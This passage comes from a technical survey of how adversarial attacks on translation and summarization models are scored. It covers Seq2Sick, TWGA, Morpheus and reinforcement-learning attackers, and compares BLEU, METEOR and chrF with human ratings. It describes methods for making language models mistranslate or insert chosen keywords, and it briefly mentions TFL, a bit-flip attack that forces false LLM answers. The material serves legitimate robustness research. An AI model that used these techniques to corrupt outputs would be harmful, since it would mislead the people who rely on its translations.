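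Researchers have continued to score inputs with BLEU. *Vision-fused Attack* (2024) defines a valid attack on translation as one that keeps the input similar to the original but makes the output worse, and it still names BLEU as the typical measure of input similarity.

### Outputs that pass the non-overlap test

Cheng and colleagues define the non-overlapping attack as one whose output shares no words with the clean output. Their loss is weaker, because it pushes each original word out of its position but doesn't stop the word from appearing elsewhere. Their success test has the same weakness, because it compares the outputs position by position.

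In one Seq2Sick example, the clean summary of a news sentence about Asia's leaders was "asia 's leaders are a man of the world", and the attack changed it to "a vision for the world". The attack succeeds because no position holds the same word in both summaries, but three of the five words in the new summary also occur in the old one.

An adversarial output could pass the test without any change in meaning. If the clean output is "police arrest two men" and the adversarial output is "the police arrest two men", every original word has moved one place to the right and no position matches. This would satisfy the loss as well as a completely new sentence would. The BLEU score between the two outputs would be 0.67, because four of five words, three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two four-word sequences still match. For all its faults, BLEU is better suited than the position test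 to detecting this kind of failure. Cheng and colleagues give no BLEU scores for the outputs, so it is unclear how many of the successes above were of this kind.

TextAttack, a software library of attacks on language models, has another version of the test. It compares the outputs only up to the end of the shorter one, counts the positions that differ, and divides by the length of the clean output. The attack succeeds only if the result is exactly 1, so an output shorter than the clean one always fails. For example, "A vision for the world" differs at all five of its positions but scores 5/9. The shifted police sentence scores 4/4 and passes.

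The library's version even counts the clearest success among the paper's published examples as a failure. In that example, the attack changed the summary from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The two summaries have no word in common, yet the score is 5/6 because the new one is one word shorter.

### Inputs that no longer mean the same

Seq2Sick's penalties limit how many words change and favor replacements with nearby embeddings. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither of these guarantees that the sentence keeps its meaning, so they made two further checks.

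Seq2Sick reports that an online sentiment classifier changed its classification for only 11 of 500 news sentences (2.2%) after the summarization attack, and concludes that almost all the altered inputs kept their sentiment. This is weak evidence that they kept their meaning. News sentences often have no strong sentiment to lose, and a sentiment classifier ignores most of what a summary is about, such as who did something and where. Replacing "asia" with "lynn", as the attack did in the example above, changes the subject of the sentence but probably not its sentiment. The paper also gives no figure for random replacements, which might have changed the sentiment just as rarely.

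The other check was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For DUC2003 it rose from 102 to 114 with the non-overlapping attack, to 160 with one keyword and to 352 with two. Cheng and colleagues took the scores as a sign that the sentences had kept their structure. That interpretation is reasonable for the non-overlapping attack, but perplexity more than tripled with two keywords, and they don't report it for three.

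The printed examples in Seq2Sick are less reassuring than either number. To get the summary about NATO, the attack replaced one word in a sentence about the Yugoslav president, changing "has ordered most units of his army back to their barracks" to "has jean-sebastien most units of his army back to their barracks". The order is gone, but the sentence still ends with the observation that the president may well avoid an attack by the alliance. "Nato may not attack kosovo" is a fair summary of what is left. A correct model might have written the same, in which case this input is not an adversarial example.

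The same problem is more obvious in keyword attacks. To make the words "police arrest" appear in a summary, Seq2Sick changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". Cheng and colleagues point out that the attack doesn't simply insert the keywords, and explain that the model had seen the new words together with the keywords in training. But detectives are police and "apprehended" means "arrested", so the model summarized its new input rather well.

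Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) had raised this objection in *Adversarial Gain* within months of Seq2Sick's first version, which included an attack with the German keywords "Hund sitzt" (dog sits). The attack changed "A toddler is cooking with another person" to "A dog is sit with another", followed by an unknown word, and the German output began "Ein Hund sitzt". Henderson and colleagues observed that this is a correct translation. A later version of Seq2Sick uses another sentence for the same keywords, and the altered English again contains "dog".

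They also found a summary that had changed from "games standings" to "Scorers after third-round period". The outputs share no words, but the new one suits a sentence about leading scorers after the third round. As a replacement for the overlap test they proposed the adversarial gain, the distance between the two outputs divided by the distance between the two inputs:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{D\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big)}{D(x,\, x')}$$

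Here $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are the clean and adversarial outputs, and $D$ is a distance between sentence embeddings. A large change in the output counts for less if the input also changed a lot. The average gain was 2.2 for pairs of ordinary news texts and 134.6 for Seq2Sick's inputs.

The ratio also has a weakness, because it becomes enormous when the input distance is close to zero. In one of their examples, the attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" before the word "government". The embedding distance between the inputs was almost zero, so the gain came to 4,694. A reader would notice this change, so the small distance reflects a limitation of the embeddings more than a similarity between the sentences. A few such cases could account for most of the average.

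### Wu and colleagues' corrected test

Six years after Seq2Sick, *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often targeted attacks succeed by changing what the correct translation is. Some of these attacks try to insert a word that is missing from the reference translation, and others try to remove a word that the reference contains. Researchers judge both kinds against the reference for the original input, which is sound only if the altered input still means the same. But nothing stops the attacks from replacing the word whose translation they target. If an attack changes "working" to "sleeping", the Chinese word for "sleeping" appears in the translation and the word for "working" disappears. The attack then succeeds by either criterion, although the translation is correct.

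Wu and colleagues reran several attacks on an English–Chinese transformer and looked up the targeted words in a bilingual dictionary. They classed an insertion as invalid if the attack had added a source word that translates to the target, and a removal as invalid if it had deleted one. Seq2Sick inserted its keyword in 59.2% of cases, but 44.2% of these successes were invalid, so its valid success rate was about 33%. For Targeted Flips, a removal attack guided by gradients, excluding invalid removals lowered the rate from 45.6% to about 15%. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random removed the targeted word in 53.9% of cases, more often than Targeted Flips did, because removing a word from the source tends to remove its translation from the output.

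The dictionary check is only approximate. It would miss "detectives" if the dictionary doesn't list that word under the Chinese for "police", and it would wrongly reject an attack that swapped the source word for an unlisted synonym. These errors shift the measured success rate in opposite directions, and they would have to be very large to justify the original success rates.

Wu and colleagues instead propose a setting in which the attacker chooses a word in the source sentence and may change anything except that word. The attack succeeds if the translation contains none of the word's dictionary translations. Checking several translations is necessary because changing the surrounding words can legitimately lead the model to choose another sense. The altered sentence must also be fluent and meaningful, since a word in gibberish has no correct translation. The test requires no human reference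 translation, so it works on any collection of source sentences.

They also designed an attack for this setting, the Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack (TWGA). Seq2Sick moves one candidate sentence through the embedding space, whereas TWGA keeps a probability for every vocabulary word at every position of the input and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. It then samples up to 100 sentences per input from these probabilities, stopping when one succeeds. TWGA also penalizes unnatural sentences, using a forward and a backward language model.

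The adversarial part of the loss will look familiar. Let $H$ be the set of tokens that make up the forbidden translations, $V$ the output vocabulary and $\mu$ a margin. At each output step the loss is

$$\sum_{h \in H} \max\Big(z^{(h)} - \max_{y \in V \setminus H} z^{(y)} + \mu,\ 0\Big)$$

For a single forbidden token, this is Seq2Sick's non-overlap hinge with $\mu$ in place of $\epsilon$, plus a constant that doesn't affect the search. But TWGA applies it to the same forbidden tokens at every step of the output, so a forbidden word is still penalized if it moves one place to the right, unlike in the police example.

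The table compares attacks on the transformer under the old and corrected tests. For the corrected test, Wu and colleagues reversed Seq2Sick's loss so that it removes a word. The last column comes from human ratings of 100 sentences on which all the rated attacks had succeeded.

| Attack | Success, old test | Invalid share of these | Success, corrected test | Altered sentences rated fully meaningful |
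|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 53.9% | 64.1% | 10.6% | not rated |
| TextFooler, with gradients | 84.6% | 60.8% | 32.8% | 30% |
| Targeted Flips | 45.6% | 67.7% | 34.5% | 26% |
| Seq2Sick | 59.2% | 44.2% | 47.2% | 21% |
| TWGA | not tested | not tested | 72.9% | 34% |

Random replacement now does badly, as it should, and every other attack succeeds at least three times as often. TWGA succeeded most often and needed about 30 runs of the model per example. Against an older recurrent model, its success rate was 82.8%, compared with 57.7% for Seq2Sick. Against the transformer, on a much larger set of nearly 54,000 cases from web text, TWGA succeeded 57.9% of the time and Seq2Sick 42.4%.

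These success rates count attacks whether or not the altered sentence is meaningful. Wu and colleagues stress that only 6% of TWGA's sentences were meaningless, but another 60% got the middle rating, "mediocre". If the ratings held for all successful attacks, about a quarter of TWGA's attempts and about a tenth of Seq2Sick's would have produced a fully meaningful sentence with a mistranslated word. The rated sentences were ones that every attack could break, so they may not be typical.

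The correct translation of the chosen word can also change when the attacker leaves that word alone. For example, if an attacker changes "he carried the bucket" to "he kicked the bucket", a good translation contains no word for a bucket. The corrected setting also covers only attacks that remove a word from the translation. Inserting a harmful word, the original purpose of the keyword attack, is harder to test this way because the attacker may put the keyword's meaning anywhere in the source sentence.

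### Success rates with different meanings

The main advantage of a purpose-built loss is its useful gradient. BLEU counts matching words, so a small change to an input embedding doesn't affect it unless an output word changes. A hinge loss on the logits changes with every small movement of the embedding and indicates which input words to alter, even while the output is still intact. It can also express goals that BLEU can't, such as making a particular word appear in the output.

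The drawback is that each goal comes with its own success test, and results then stop being comparable. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, ran Seq2Sick on Marian, a family of transformer translation models, with the French and German words for "war" as keywords. In the same year, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, adapted it to an untargeted test, which an attack passes if it cuts the translation's BLEU score against the reference by more than half. Seq2Sick's success rates on translation now include the following:

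| Test of success | Attacked model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| a randomly chosen keyword appears | recurrent, English–German | 100.0% |
| the word for "war" appears | Marian, English–French | 86.7% |
| the word for "war" appears | Marian, English–German | 27.4% |
| BLEU falls by more than half | Marian, English–French | 27.0% |
| BLEU falls by more than half | Marian, English–German | 35.6% |

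The French model looks far more vulnerable than the German one on the keyword test but slightly less vulnerable on the BLEU test. Neither result is wrong, but which model seems safer depends on which test a reader sees.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues also proposed a keyword attack. Like Seq2Sick, it targets the position where the keyword is closest to being the top-ranked word, but it uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, instead of a hinge loss. It measures similarity between words with a language model's embeddings, because they doubted that distances in the translation model's embeddings reflect meaning. The attack inserted "war" in 99.3% of the French translations and 83.8% of the German ones.

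For the same successful attacks, they report the relative decrease in BLEU and treat a larger decrease as better. On French with "war", Seq2Sick does better on this measure, with 0.28 against 0.20. Ebrahimi and colleagues had treated a smaller decrease as better for their targeted attacks, because they wanted the rest of the translation to stay intact. A keyword attacker who wants to go unnoticed would presumably also prefer a smaller decrease.

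An example from the same experiments shows that an attack can meet a precise goal without causing a translation error. The goal was to make "programme" appear in the French translation of a sentence about a "rescue package". Seq2Sick changed "package" to "Programs", which invites the objection that Wu and colleagues made a year later. The newer attack changed only a distant word, "bureaucracy", to the misspelled "workforc", and the model switched from "plan de sauvetage" to "programme de sauvetage". Both are acceptable translations of "rescue package". The keyword had been the model's second choice at that position, and a good model's second choice is often a synonym. Checking the altered input for translations of the keyword would not reveal this, because the attack never inserted one.

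Results from attacks with the same name may not be comparable either. TextAttack's version of Seq2Sick ranks the input words by importance and greedily replaces them with neighbors in an embedding space, leaving very common words unchanged. It doesn't use gradient descent, group lasso or a hinge loss, and by default it uses the library's own version of the non-overlap test. Any of these differences could make its success rate differ from the original's.

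The relative decrease makes untargeted attacks easier to compare across papers, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker searched. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) reports decreases of up to 0.64 in BLEU and 0.62 in chrF for attacks on commercial translation services, along with input similarity. Keyword attacks have no such common scale, and researchers still write new losses for them. *TFL* (2026) makes large language models give chosen false answers, using a loss that raises the probability of the attacker's keywords, much as Seq2Sick's does. But the attack flips bits in the model's stored parameters and leaves the question unchanged, so comparing the inputs would give a perfect BLEU score of 1.

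## Scoring meaning on both sides: the 2019 comparison of BLEU, METEOR and chrF

The relative decrease depends only on the outputs, so an attacker who replaces the source sentence with an unrelated one will get a value close to 1 from any working translation system. Michel and colleagues therefore proposed scoring both sides of an attack together. Their criterion is that an attack should keep the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation.

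### One score for input and output

Let $x$ be the original input, $\hat{x}$ the altered input, $y$ the reference, $y_M$ the clean output and $\hat{y}_M$ the adversarial output. The source similarity $s_{\text{src}}(x, \hat{x})$ is an input comparison on a scale from 0 to 1. The target similarity $s_{\text{tgt}}$ compares an output with the reference on the same scale. In this notation, the relative decrease is

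$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M) - s_{\text{tgt}}(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M)}\right)$$

and the success score is the sum

$$S = s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}}$$

An attack succeeds if $S$ is above 1, or equivalently if $d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$. The translation must therefore lose a larger share of its score than the source sentence lost. The threshold is 1 because two useless strategies score exactly 1. Changing nothing gives a source similarity of 1 and a relative decrease in the target score of 0, while substituting an unrelated sentence ideally gives 0 and 1.

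The sum can hide large differences. A score of 1.1 could come from a barely visible change that lowers the translation's quality by a tenth, or from a half-rewritten sentence that lowers it by 60%. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts and using $S$ only where a single number is necessary. They also suggest extending the score to keyword attacks such as Seq2Sick. The target side would account for whether the keyword appears in the output, and the source side for whether its translation is absent from the input. Five years later, Wu and colleagues used a dictionary check to test much the same thing.

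The formulas work with any measure of similarity. Human ratings would be best, but they are slow and expensive, so Michel and colleagues compared BLEU with two other automatic metrics, METEOR and chrF.

### How METEOR and chrF work

METEOR pairs up the words of the two sentences before it scores them. Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, describe four kinds of match: identical words, words with the same stem, synonyms from the WordNet database, and phrases from a table of paraphrases. In English, an identical word earns full credit, a synonym 0.8, and a shared stem or a paraphrase 0.6. Content words count three times as much as function words such as "the". METEOR then computes a precision $P$, the credited share of the candidate's words, and a recall $R$, the credited share of the reference's words:

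$$\text{METEOR} = \left(1 - \gamma \left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^{\beta}\right) \cdot \frac{P R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}$$

For English, $\alpha$ is 0.85, which weights recall much more heavily than precision. The bracketed term penalizes broken word order, where $m$ is the number of matched words and $c$ is the number of unbroken runs they form. Michel and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a penalty for longer sentences.

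In the police sentence from the discussion of BLEU, METEOR should match "assists" with "helps", which BLEU would count as an error. But METEOR handles typos no better than BLEU does. Neither "hleps" nor "arrests" matches "helps" in any of the four ways, so both altered sentences get the same score. METEOR is also more limited in French, where it has no synonyms and a shared stem counts for only 0.2.

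Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015. It ignores spaces and compares sequences of one to six characters. Let $P$ and $R$ be the precision and recall averaged over the six lengths. The version in this comparison gives more weight to recall, with $\beta = 2$:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\, P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Compare "hleps" with "helps". All five letters match. Of the four letter pairs in "hleps", only "ps" also occurs in "helps", and no longer sequence matches. A five-letter word has no six-letter sequences, so the average covers five lengths:

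$$P = R = \frac{1 + \tfrac14 + 0 + 0 + 0}{5} = 0.25$$

The two words have the same length, so precision and recall are equal and the score is 0.25. "Arrests" scores 0.07 because it shares only two single letters with "helps". In the full police sentence, the typo scores 0.91 and "arrests" scores 0.85. Both scored 0.75 with BLEU.

Here chrF gives the harmless change the higher score because of spelling, not meaning. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' German example, it wrongly gives the harmless typo the lower score. Compared with "nacht" (night), "nahct" scores 0.25, while the real word "nackt" (naked) scores 0.33.

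### Three ways to replace a word

Michel and colleagues tested the metrics on three attacks of their own, which all maximize the same adversarial loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\hat{x}, y) = \sum_{t} \log\big(1 - p(y_t \mid \hat{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct next word, given that the translation has been correct so far, and $1 - p$ is the probability of an error at that step.

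Unlike the log-loss that Ebrahimi and colleagues maximized, this loss directs the attack at words that the model still gets right, much as the limit in Seq2Sick's hinge loss does. Lowering a correct word's probability from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the new loss by 2.3, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.1. With the ordinary log-loss, the two gains are reversed.

As in Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack, the attacker uses the gradient to find the best replacement, and repeats this until three words have changed. The attacks differ only in which replacements they allow:

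- The unconstrained attack may use any word in the vocabulary.
- The nearest-neighbor attack may use only the ten words whose embeddings are closest to that of the original word.
- The character-swap attack switches two neighboring letters inside the word, and the result must not be a word the model knows. If no swap works, it repeats the last letter, so "Ils" (they) becomes "Ilss".

For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?), the unconstrained attack replaced the first word with "construisant" (building), the nearest-neighbor attack with "interrogez" (interrogate), and the character-swap attack with "Puorquoi". Only the character swap preserves the meaning of the question. Neighbors in the embedding space can be related without being synonyms, as "pourquoi" and "interrogez" are.

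A model that reads whole words treats any misspelled word as unknown, so the character-swap attack mostly amounts to choosing three words to hide from it. Michel and colleagues also attacked models that read subwords and can still recognize parts of a misspelled word.

### Agreement with human ratings

To find out which metric best matches human judgment, Michel and colleagues had French and English speakers rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. A 0 meant that the meaning was completely different or that one sentence was meaningless. A 2 meant that some key information differed, and a 3 that only details did. A 4 meant that the meaning was essentially the same but some expressions were unnatural, and a 5 that the meaning was essentially the same and both sentences were well formed. Raters got no special instructions about typos, which presumably belong at 4 if the word is still readable.

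The French part had 900 pairs of original and altered inputs, 300 from each attack, split equally among sentences with one, two and three changed words. The English part had 1,200 pairs, each an output and its reference; 900 of the outputs were adversarial and 300 were clean. Two people rated every pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. All the sentences came from attacks on one recurrent French–English model. The table gives each metric's correlation (Pearson's $r$) with the ratings.

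| Rated pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French inputs, all attacks | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| French inputs, unconstrained | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| French inputs, nearest neighbor | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French inputs, character swap | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| English outputs | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF has the highest correlation in every row. Its lead over METEOR is statistically significant for the French inputs as a whole but not for the English outputs, where METEOR can match synonyms. The number of changed words doesn't explain chrF's lead, although a metric could do fairly well on the French inputs just by reflecting that number. Among sentences with the same number of changed words, chrF's correlation was still between 0.49 and 0.59, compared with 0.33 to 0.40 for BLEU.

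Even the best of these correlations are modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line fit to the metric explains. For chrF this is 34% in French and 25% in English, and for BLEU it is 17% and 13%. On character swaps chrF explains only 15%, possibly because raters gave most of these sentences similar scores, which would leave little variation to explain.

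A larger study found much smaller differences between the metrics. Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text*, collected 14,400 judgments of English sentences that six programs had edited. For half of these judgments, judges chose which of two edited versions of a sentence better preserved its meaning. They chose the version with the higher chrF score in 83.6% of cases. The figure was 82.1% for BLEU, 80.9% for METEOR and 82.7% for edit distance, a count of changed characters.

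The two studies tested metrics on tasks of different difficulty. Some of the six programs replaced a few letters, while others rewrote the whole sentence, often badly. Almost any metric can distinguish a light edit from a bad rewrite. A metric used in an attack paper has to rank sentences that differ from the original by one to three words, which is closer to what Michel and colleagues tested.

### Success scores for the three attacks

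Michel and colleagues chose chrF for both sides on the strength of these correlations. They report all scores on a scale of 0 to 100, so the threshold for $S$ becomes 100. Adding up their figures for the recurrent French–English model that reads whole words, with three changed words per sentence, gives:

| Attack | Source chrF | Relative decrease in chrF | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
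| Nearest neighbor | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| Character swap | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

The unconstrained attack damages the translation most, but it damages the source about as much. Only the character-swap attack exceeds the threshold of 100. The results are similar for the other models, which cover three source languages, recurrent networks and transformers, and whole words and subwords. Character swaps score between 102.8 and 110.2 in all twelve combinations. The unconstrained attack exceeds 100 once, with 100.5, and the nearest-neighbor attack never does.

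The human ratings give a rough guide to interpreting source chrF. Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78. The averages for the unconstrained and nearest-neighbor attacks are below this level. A chrF above 78 does not guarantee that a sentence kept its meaning, since the "arrests" sentence scores 85 even though its meaning changed.

Nearest-neighbor replacements lowered target-side chrF by 15 to 16% in the recurrent word-based models and by 19 to 21% in the transformers. Transformers therefore seem more sensitive to small moves in the embedding space, although the paper doesn't explain why.

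Michel and colleagues illustrate the character-swap attack with a success and a failure. In the successful attack, the French sentence was "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", which means roughly that they reinvest the money directly by bringing more lawsuits. The attack misspelled three words, and a French reader would still understand the result. The clean output was "They direct it directly by engaging more cases", already a poor translation, and the adversarial output was just "de plus." The source chrF is 80.89 and the relative decrease 84.06, so

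$$S = 80.89 + 84.06 = 164.95$$

In the failed attack, "C'était en Juillet 1969." (it was in July 1969) became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969." The source chrF is 54.46 and the relative decrease is 0, which gives an $S$ of 54.46. But the output changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." A reader would probably call this attack a success, since both misspelled words are still easy to recognize and the translation lost the month.

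Both parts of the score are misleading here. The source chrF is low because the sentence is short, so two typos break a large share of its character sequences. On the target side, the reference is "This is from July, 1969." The standard formula gives the clean output a chrF of 0.34 and the broken one 0.35, because the broken output starts with "This is", as the reference does, and this slightly outweighs the loss of "July". The formula for the relative decrease then counts this small gain as zero.

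### The advantage of misspellings

A character swap keeps every letter of the word, and chrF counts shared letters, so the metric may favor character swaps, the attack that scored best. In the French results above, character swaps did slightly less damage to the translations than unconstrained replacements did, so their lead in $S$ comes entirely from the source side.

Michel and colleagues raise this objection in a footnote. When they measured source similarity with METEOR instead, the nearest-neighbor attack outperformed character swaps for Czech and German, but not for French. They reply that chrF agrees better with human ratings than METEOR does, even on sentences from the nearest-neighbor attack.

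This answers only part of the objection. A correlation within one attack shows whether the metric ranks that attack's sentences correctly. It would not change if chrF scored every misspelled sentence ten points too high, but that error would be enough to put character swaps first. The average human rating for each attack would settle the question, but the paper reports only correlations.

Other human judgments give the objection some support. The 2021 study by Merkhofer and colleagues included one program that replaced one to three letters and another that replaced one word with a paraphrase. The misspelled sentences won 67% of their comparisons on meaning, while the paraphrased ones won 74% with scientific abstracts and 64% with social media posts. Judges therefore considered light misspellings faithful to the original, but no more so than a well-chosen synonym. They also noticed the misspellings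 easily. When asked which version a machine had altered, they wrongly picked the original in only about 1% of comparisons with a misspelled sentence. The success score doesn't measure whether a reader would notice the attack.

Better evidence that character swaps preserve meaning comes from adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. Michel and colleagues trained word-based models entirely on altered sentences, paired with the reference translations of the originals. If an alteration changes the meaning, the model learns a wrong translation. With unconstrained replacements, the French model's BLEU score on normal text fell from 35.28 to 33.96. With character swaps it was 35.33, and the model also became less vulnerable to such attacks, with a relative decrease of 15.7% instead of 23.6%. This comparison doesn't depend on source chrF. But Michel and colleagues did not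 train a model with nearest-neighbor replacements, so the experiment can't show whether those replacements preserve meaning less well than swaps do.

The threshold is also flawed because it treats a loss of chrF in one language as equal to the same loss in another. If an attacker changes "helps" to "arrests" in the police sentence, and a faultless English–German system writes "verhaftet" instead of "hilft", the source similarity is 0.85 and the relative decrease is 0.12. Their sum, $S$, is 0.97, so the attack correctly counts as a failure. If the attacker makes the same change in the German sentence and a faultless system translates it into English, the source similarity is 0.88 and the relative decrease is 0.15. $S$ is then 1.03, so the attack counts as a success even though the translation is correct.

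### Attacks with less information

Several researchers built on the two-sided framework. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) mentions an adaptation to semantic parsing and an attack that uses the proposed metrics as reinforcement learning rewards. In 2022, Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues at the research organization MITRE published the most direct continuation, *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, which addressed the mismatch between languages and examined how much an attacker needs to know.

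They kept the definition of success, which works with any similarity metric, but allowed the relative decrease to be negative. An attacker without a reference can't tell when an edit has accidentally improved the translation, so these improvements should count against the attack.

They also calibrated chrF across languages, because its scores for the same content differ widely between them. In one example, they compared a headline about Afghanistan's presidential election with the sentence that follows it. The pair scores 0.61 in English, 0.65 in German, 0.58 in Czech and only 0.13 in Chinese. They drew random pairs of fragments from parallel texts in the same way in each language and recorded how often chrF exceeded each value. They then converted each Chinese score to the English score that random pairs exceed equally often. This raised the score of one system's Chinese translations from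 27.9 to 42.6.

The calibration makes scores more comparable across languages but does not correct chrF's bias toward spelling. That bias matters less here because the attack uses paraphrases instead of typos. It draws on 2.3 million paraphrases from an existing database to produce up to 1,000 versions of a sentence in less than a tenth of a second. The attacker then runs them through a translation system and picks the version that best combines high source similarity with low target similarity.

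Merkhofer and colleagues attacked eight systems that translate English into German, Czech or Chinese, using 1,418 segments of news text. In one condition, the attacker chose paraphrases by comparing outputs with the human reference. In the other, the attacker had no reference and used the output comparison instead. They also tested transfer, in which the attacker selects paraphrases with one system and uses them against another. For comparison, they ran TextAttack's version of Seq2Sick. In the table, an attack counts as a success if $S$, computed with calibrated chrF over the whole test set, is above 1.

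| Attack | Cases | Successes with reference | Successes without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases chosen on the attacked system | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Paraphrases chosen on one other system | 56 | 16 | 2 |
| Paraphrases chosen on all eight systems | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Paraphrases chosen on the seven other systems | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Seq2Sick on the attacked system | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Seq2Sick, transferred from one other system | 56 | 3 | 8 |

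All of these attacks lowered the translation quality of every system. A test based only on the outputs would therefore have counted them all as effective, including the Seq2Sick attacks that mostly fail here. With ordinary, uncalibrated chrF, paraphrases chosen on another system would have counted as successful in 31 cases with a reference and 9 without one, because the attacks exploited differences between the languages' scales.

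With access to the attacked system, the paraphrase attack scored between 1.10 and 1.27 when a reference was used and between 1.04 and 1.20 when it was not. Many transferred attacks scored within 0.03 of the threshold on either side, so counting successes exaggerates the differences between attacks.

The results for single sentences suggest that a reference helps mainly by showing the attacker when to leave a sentence unchanged. With a reference, the attacker found a successful paraphrase for 65% of the sentences and left the other 35% unchanged because nothing worked. Without one, the attacker succeeded about as often (66%) but also altered nearly all the remaining sentences, and these edits harmed the source more than the translation.

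Some small edits changed the translation greatly. In a long sentence about criticism of *The Times*, the attack only added a stray "'s" after a comma, and one German system translated the result as a sentence meaning "The Times is an American actress". The source similarity was 0.99 and the relative decrease was 0.89, so $S$ is 1.88. In another case, the attacker changed "a recently detected mine" to "most recently detected mine", and the German translation omitted the mine.

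All these scores compare the adversarial output with a reference for the original sentence, which no longer fits if the paraphrase changed the meaning. Human raters can avoid this problem by judging the output against the altered input. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite English texts so that they are harder to translate (*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, 2026). Ten native German speakers rated the original and rewritten sentences and their translations on a scale from 1 to 100. Average translation quality fell from 56.5 for the originals to 41.3 for the rewrites, while the naturalness of the English fell from 67.1 to 60.0.

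Nobody rated whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. During training, a rewrite got the full reward for similarity if its sentence embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 with the original's. An earlier version of the reward kept rising with similarity, but it led the model to make only minimal edits. Under the looser rule, an attempt to "flog poshness to the little people" became an attempt at "slumming it with the common folk", which changed the meaning from selling luxury to ordinary people to living like them. The ratings can show that the new sentence is harder to translate, but a source similarity score would still be needed to show that it is an attack on the original.

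## Attacks that use BLEU itself as the quantity to optimize

Most of the attacks above optimize one quantity and report another. Michel and colleagues, for example, searched using the model's word probabilities and judged the results with chrF. An altered input that does well by one measure may do badly by the other. Searching for the input whose output has the lowest BLEU would remove this mismatch, but BLEU has no useful gradient.

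Suppose a model translates a sentence perfectly as "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", with a probability of 0.6 for "helps" and 0.4 for "arrests". BLEU stays at 1 while "helps" is more probable and drops to 0.75 once "arrests" becomes more probable. BLEU's slope with respect to these probabilities is zero everywhere except at the drop, where it is undefined.

People who train translation models to raise BLEU have the same problem. *Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score* (Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov, 2017) describes two common solutions. One is to optimize a substitute that has a gradient, such as cross-entropy. The other is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, here BLEU. According to *Don't Take It Literally* (2021), most earlier attempts to optimize BLEU used reinforcement learning.

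Zhukov and colleagues replaced actual matches with expected ones. In the example, "helps" would count as 0.6 of a match, a number that changes smoothly with the input. Their formula gives a lower bound on the expected BLEU score, which suits training, but an attacker wants to lower BLEU and so would need an upper bound.

### Trying every edit

When there are few possible edits, an attacker can try them all. Morpheus, the attack introduced in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020), changes only the inflections of words. For each noun, verb and adjective in a sentence, it translates the sentence with every available form of the word and keeps the form that lowers BLEU most. The search stays small because a word usually has fewer than five forms.

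On English–French news, Morpheus lowered a large transformer's BLEU score from 43.16 to 20.57, while random inflections lowered it to 30.41. In one example, it changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News" in a sentence about an Israeli air strike in Syria, and the French output was about Nicolas Sarkozy traveling to the Congo. Tan and colleagues asked native speakers of American English to compare 130 altered sentences, each of which had lowered BLEU by more than 15 points, with the originals. In 81% of the judgments, the speakers rated the altered sentence "likely" or "highly likely" to mean the same as the original.

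This kind of search works badly when most edits leave the score unchanged and a few make it drop suddenly. Unsmoothed sentence-level BLEU often behaves this way because so many of its scores are zero. Tan and colleagues also tried chrF as the search score, which worked about as well overall but led to more outputs about Sarkozy.

### An agent trained to lower BLEU

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that edits source sentences. The agent moves through a sentence from left to right, either keeping each token or replacing it with one of up to twelve neighbors in the embedding space. After the last token, the attacked model translates the edited sentence, and the agent's reward includes the relative decrease in BLEU.

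A second network, the discriminator, limits how far the agent can go. It reads the edited source next to the reference translation and estimates the probability that the two match. The agent edits a batch of $N = 50$ sentences at once and receives this reward at each step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the discriminator has rejected every sentence} \\ \frac{1}{N}\sum 0.5\, r_s & \text{if some survive, before the last token} \\ \frac{1}{N}\sum (0.5\, r_s + 10\, r_d) & \text{if some survive, at the last token} \end{cases}$$

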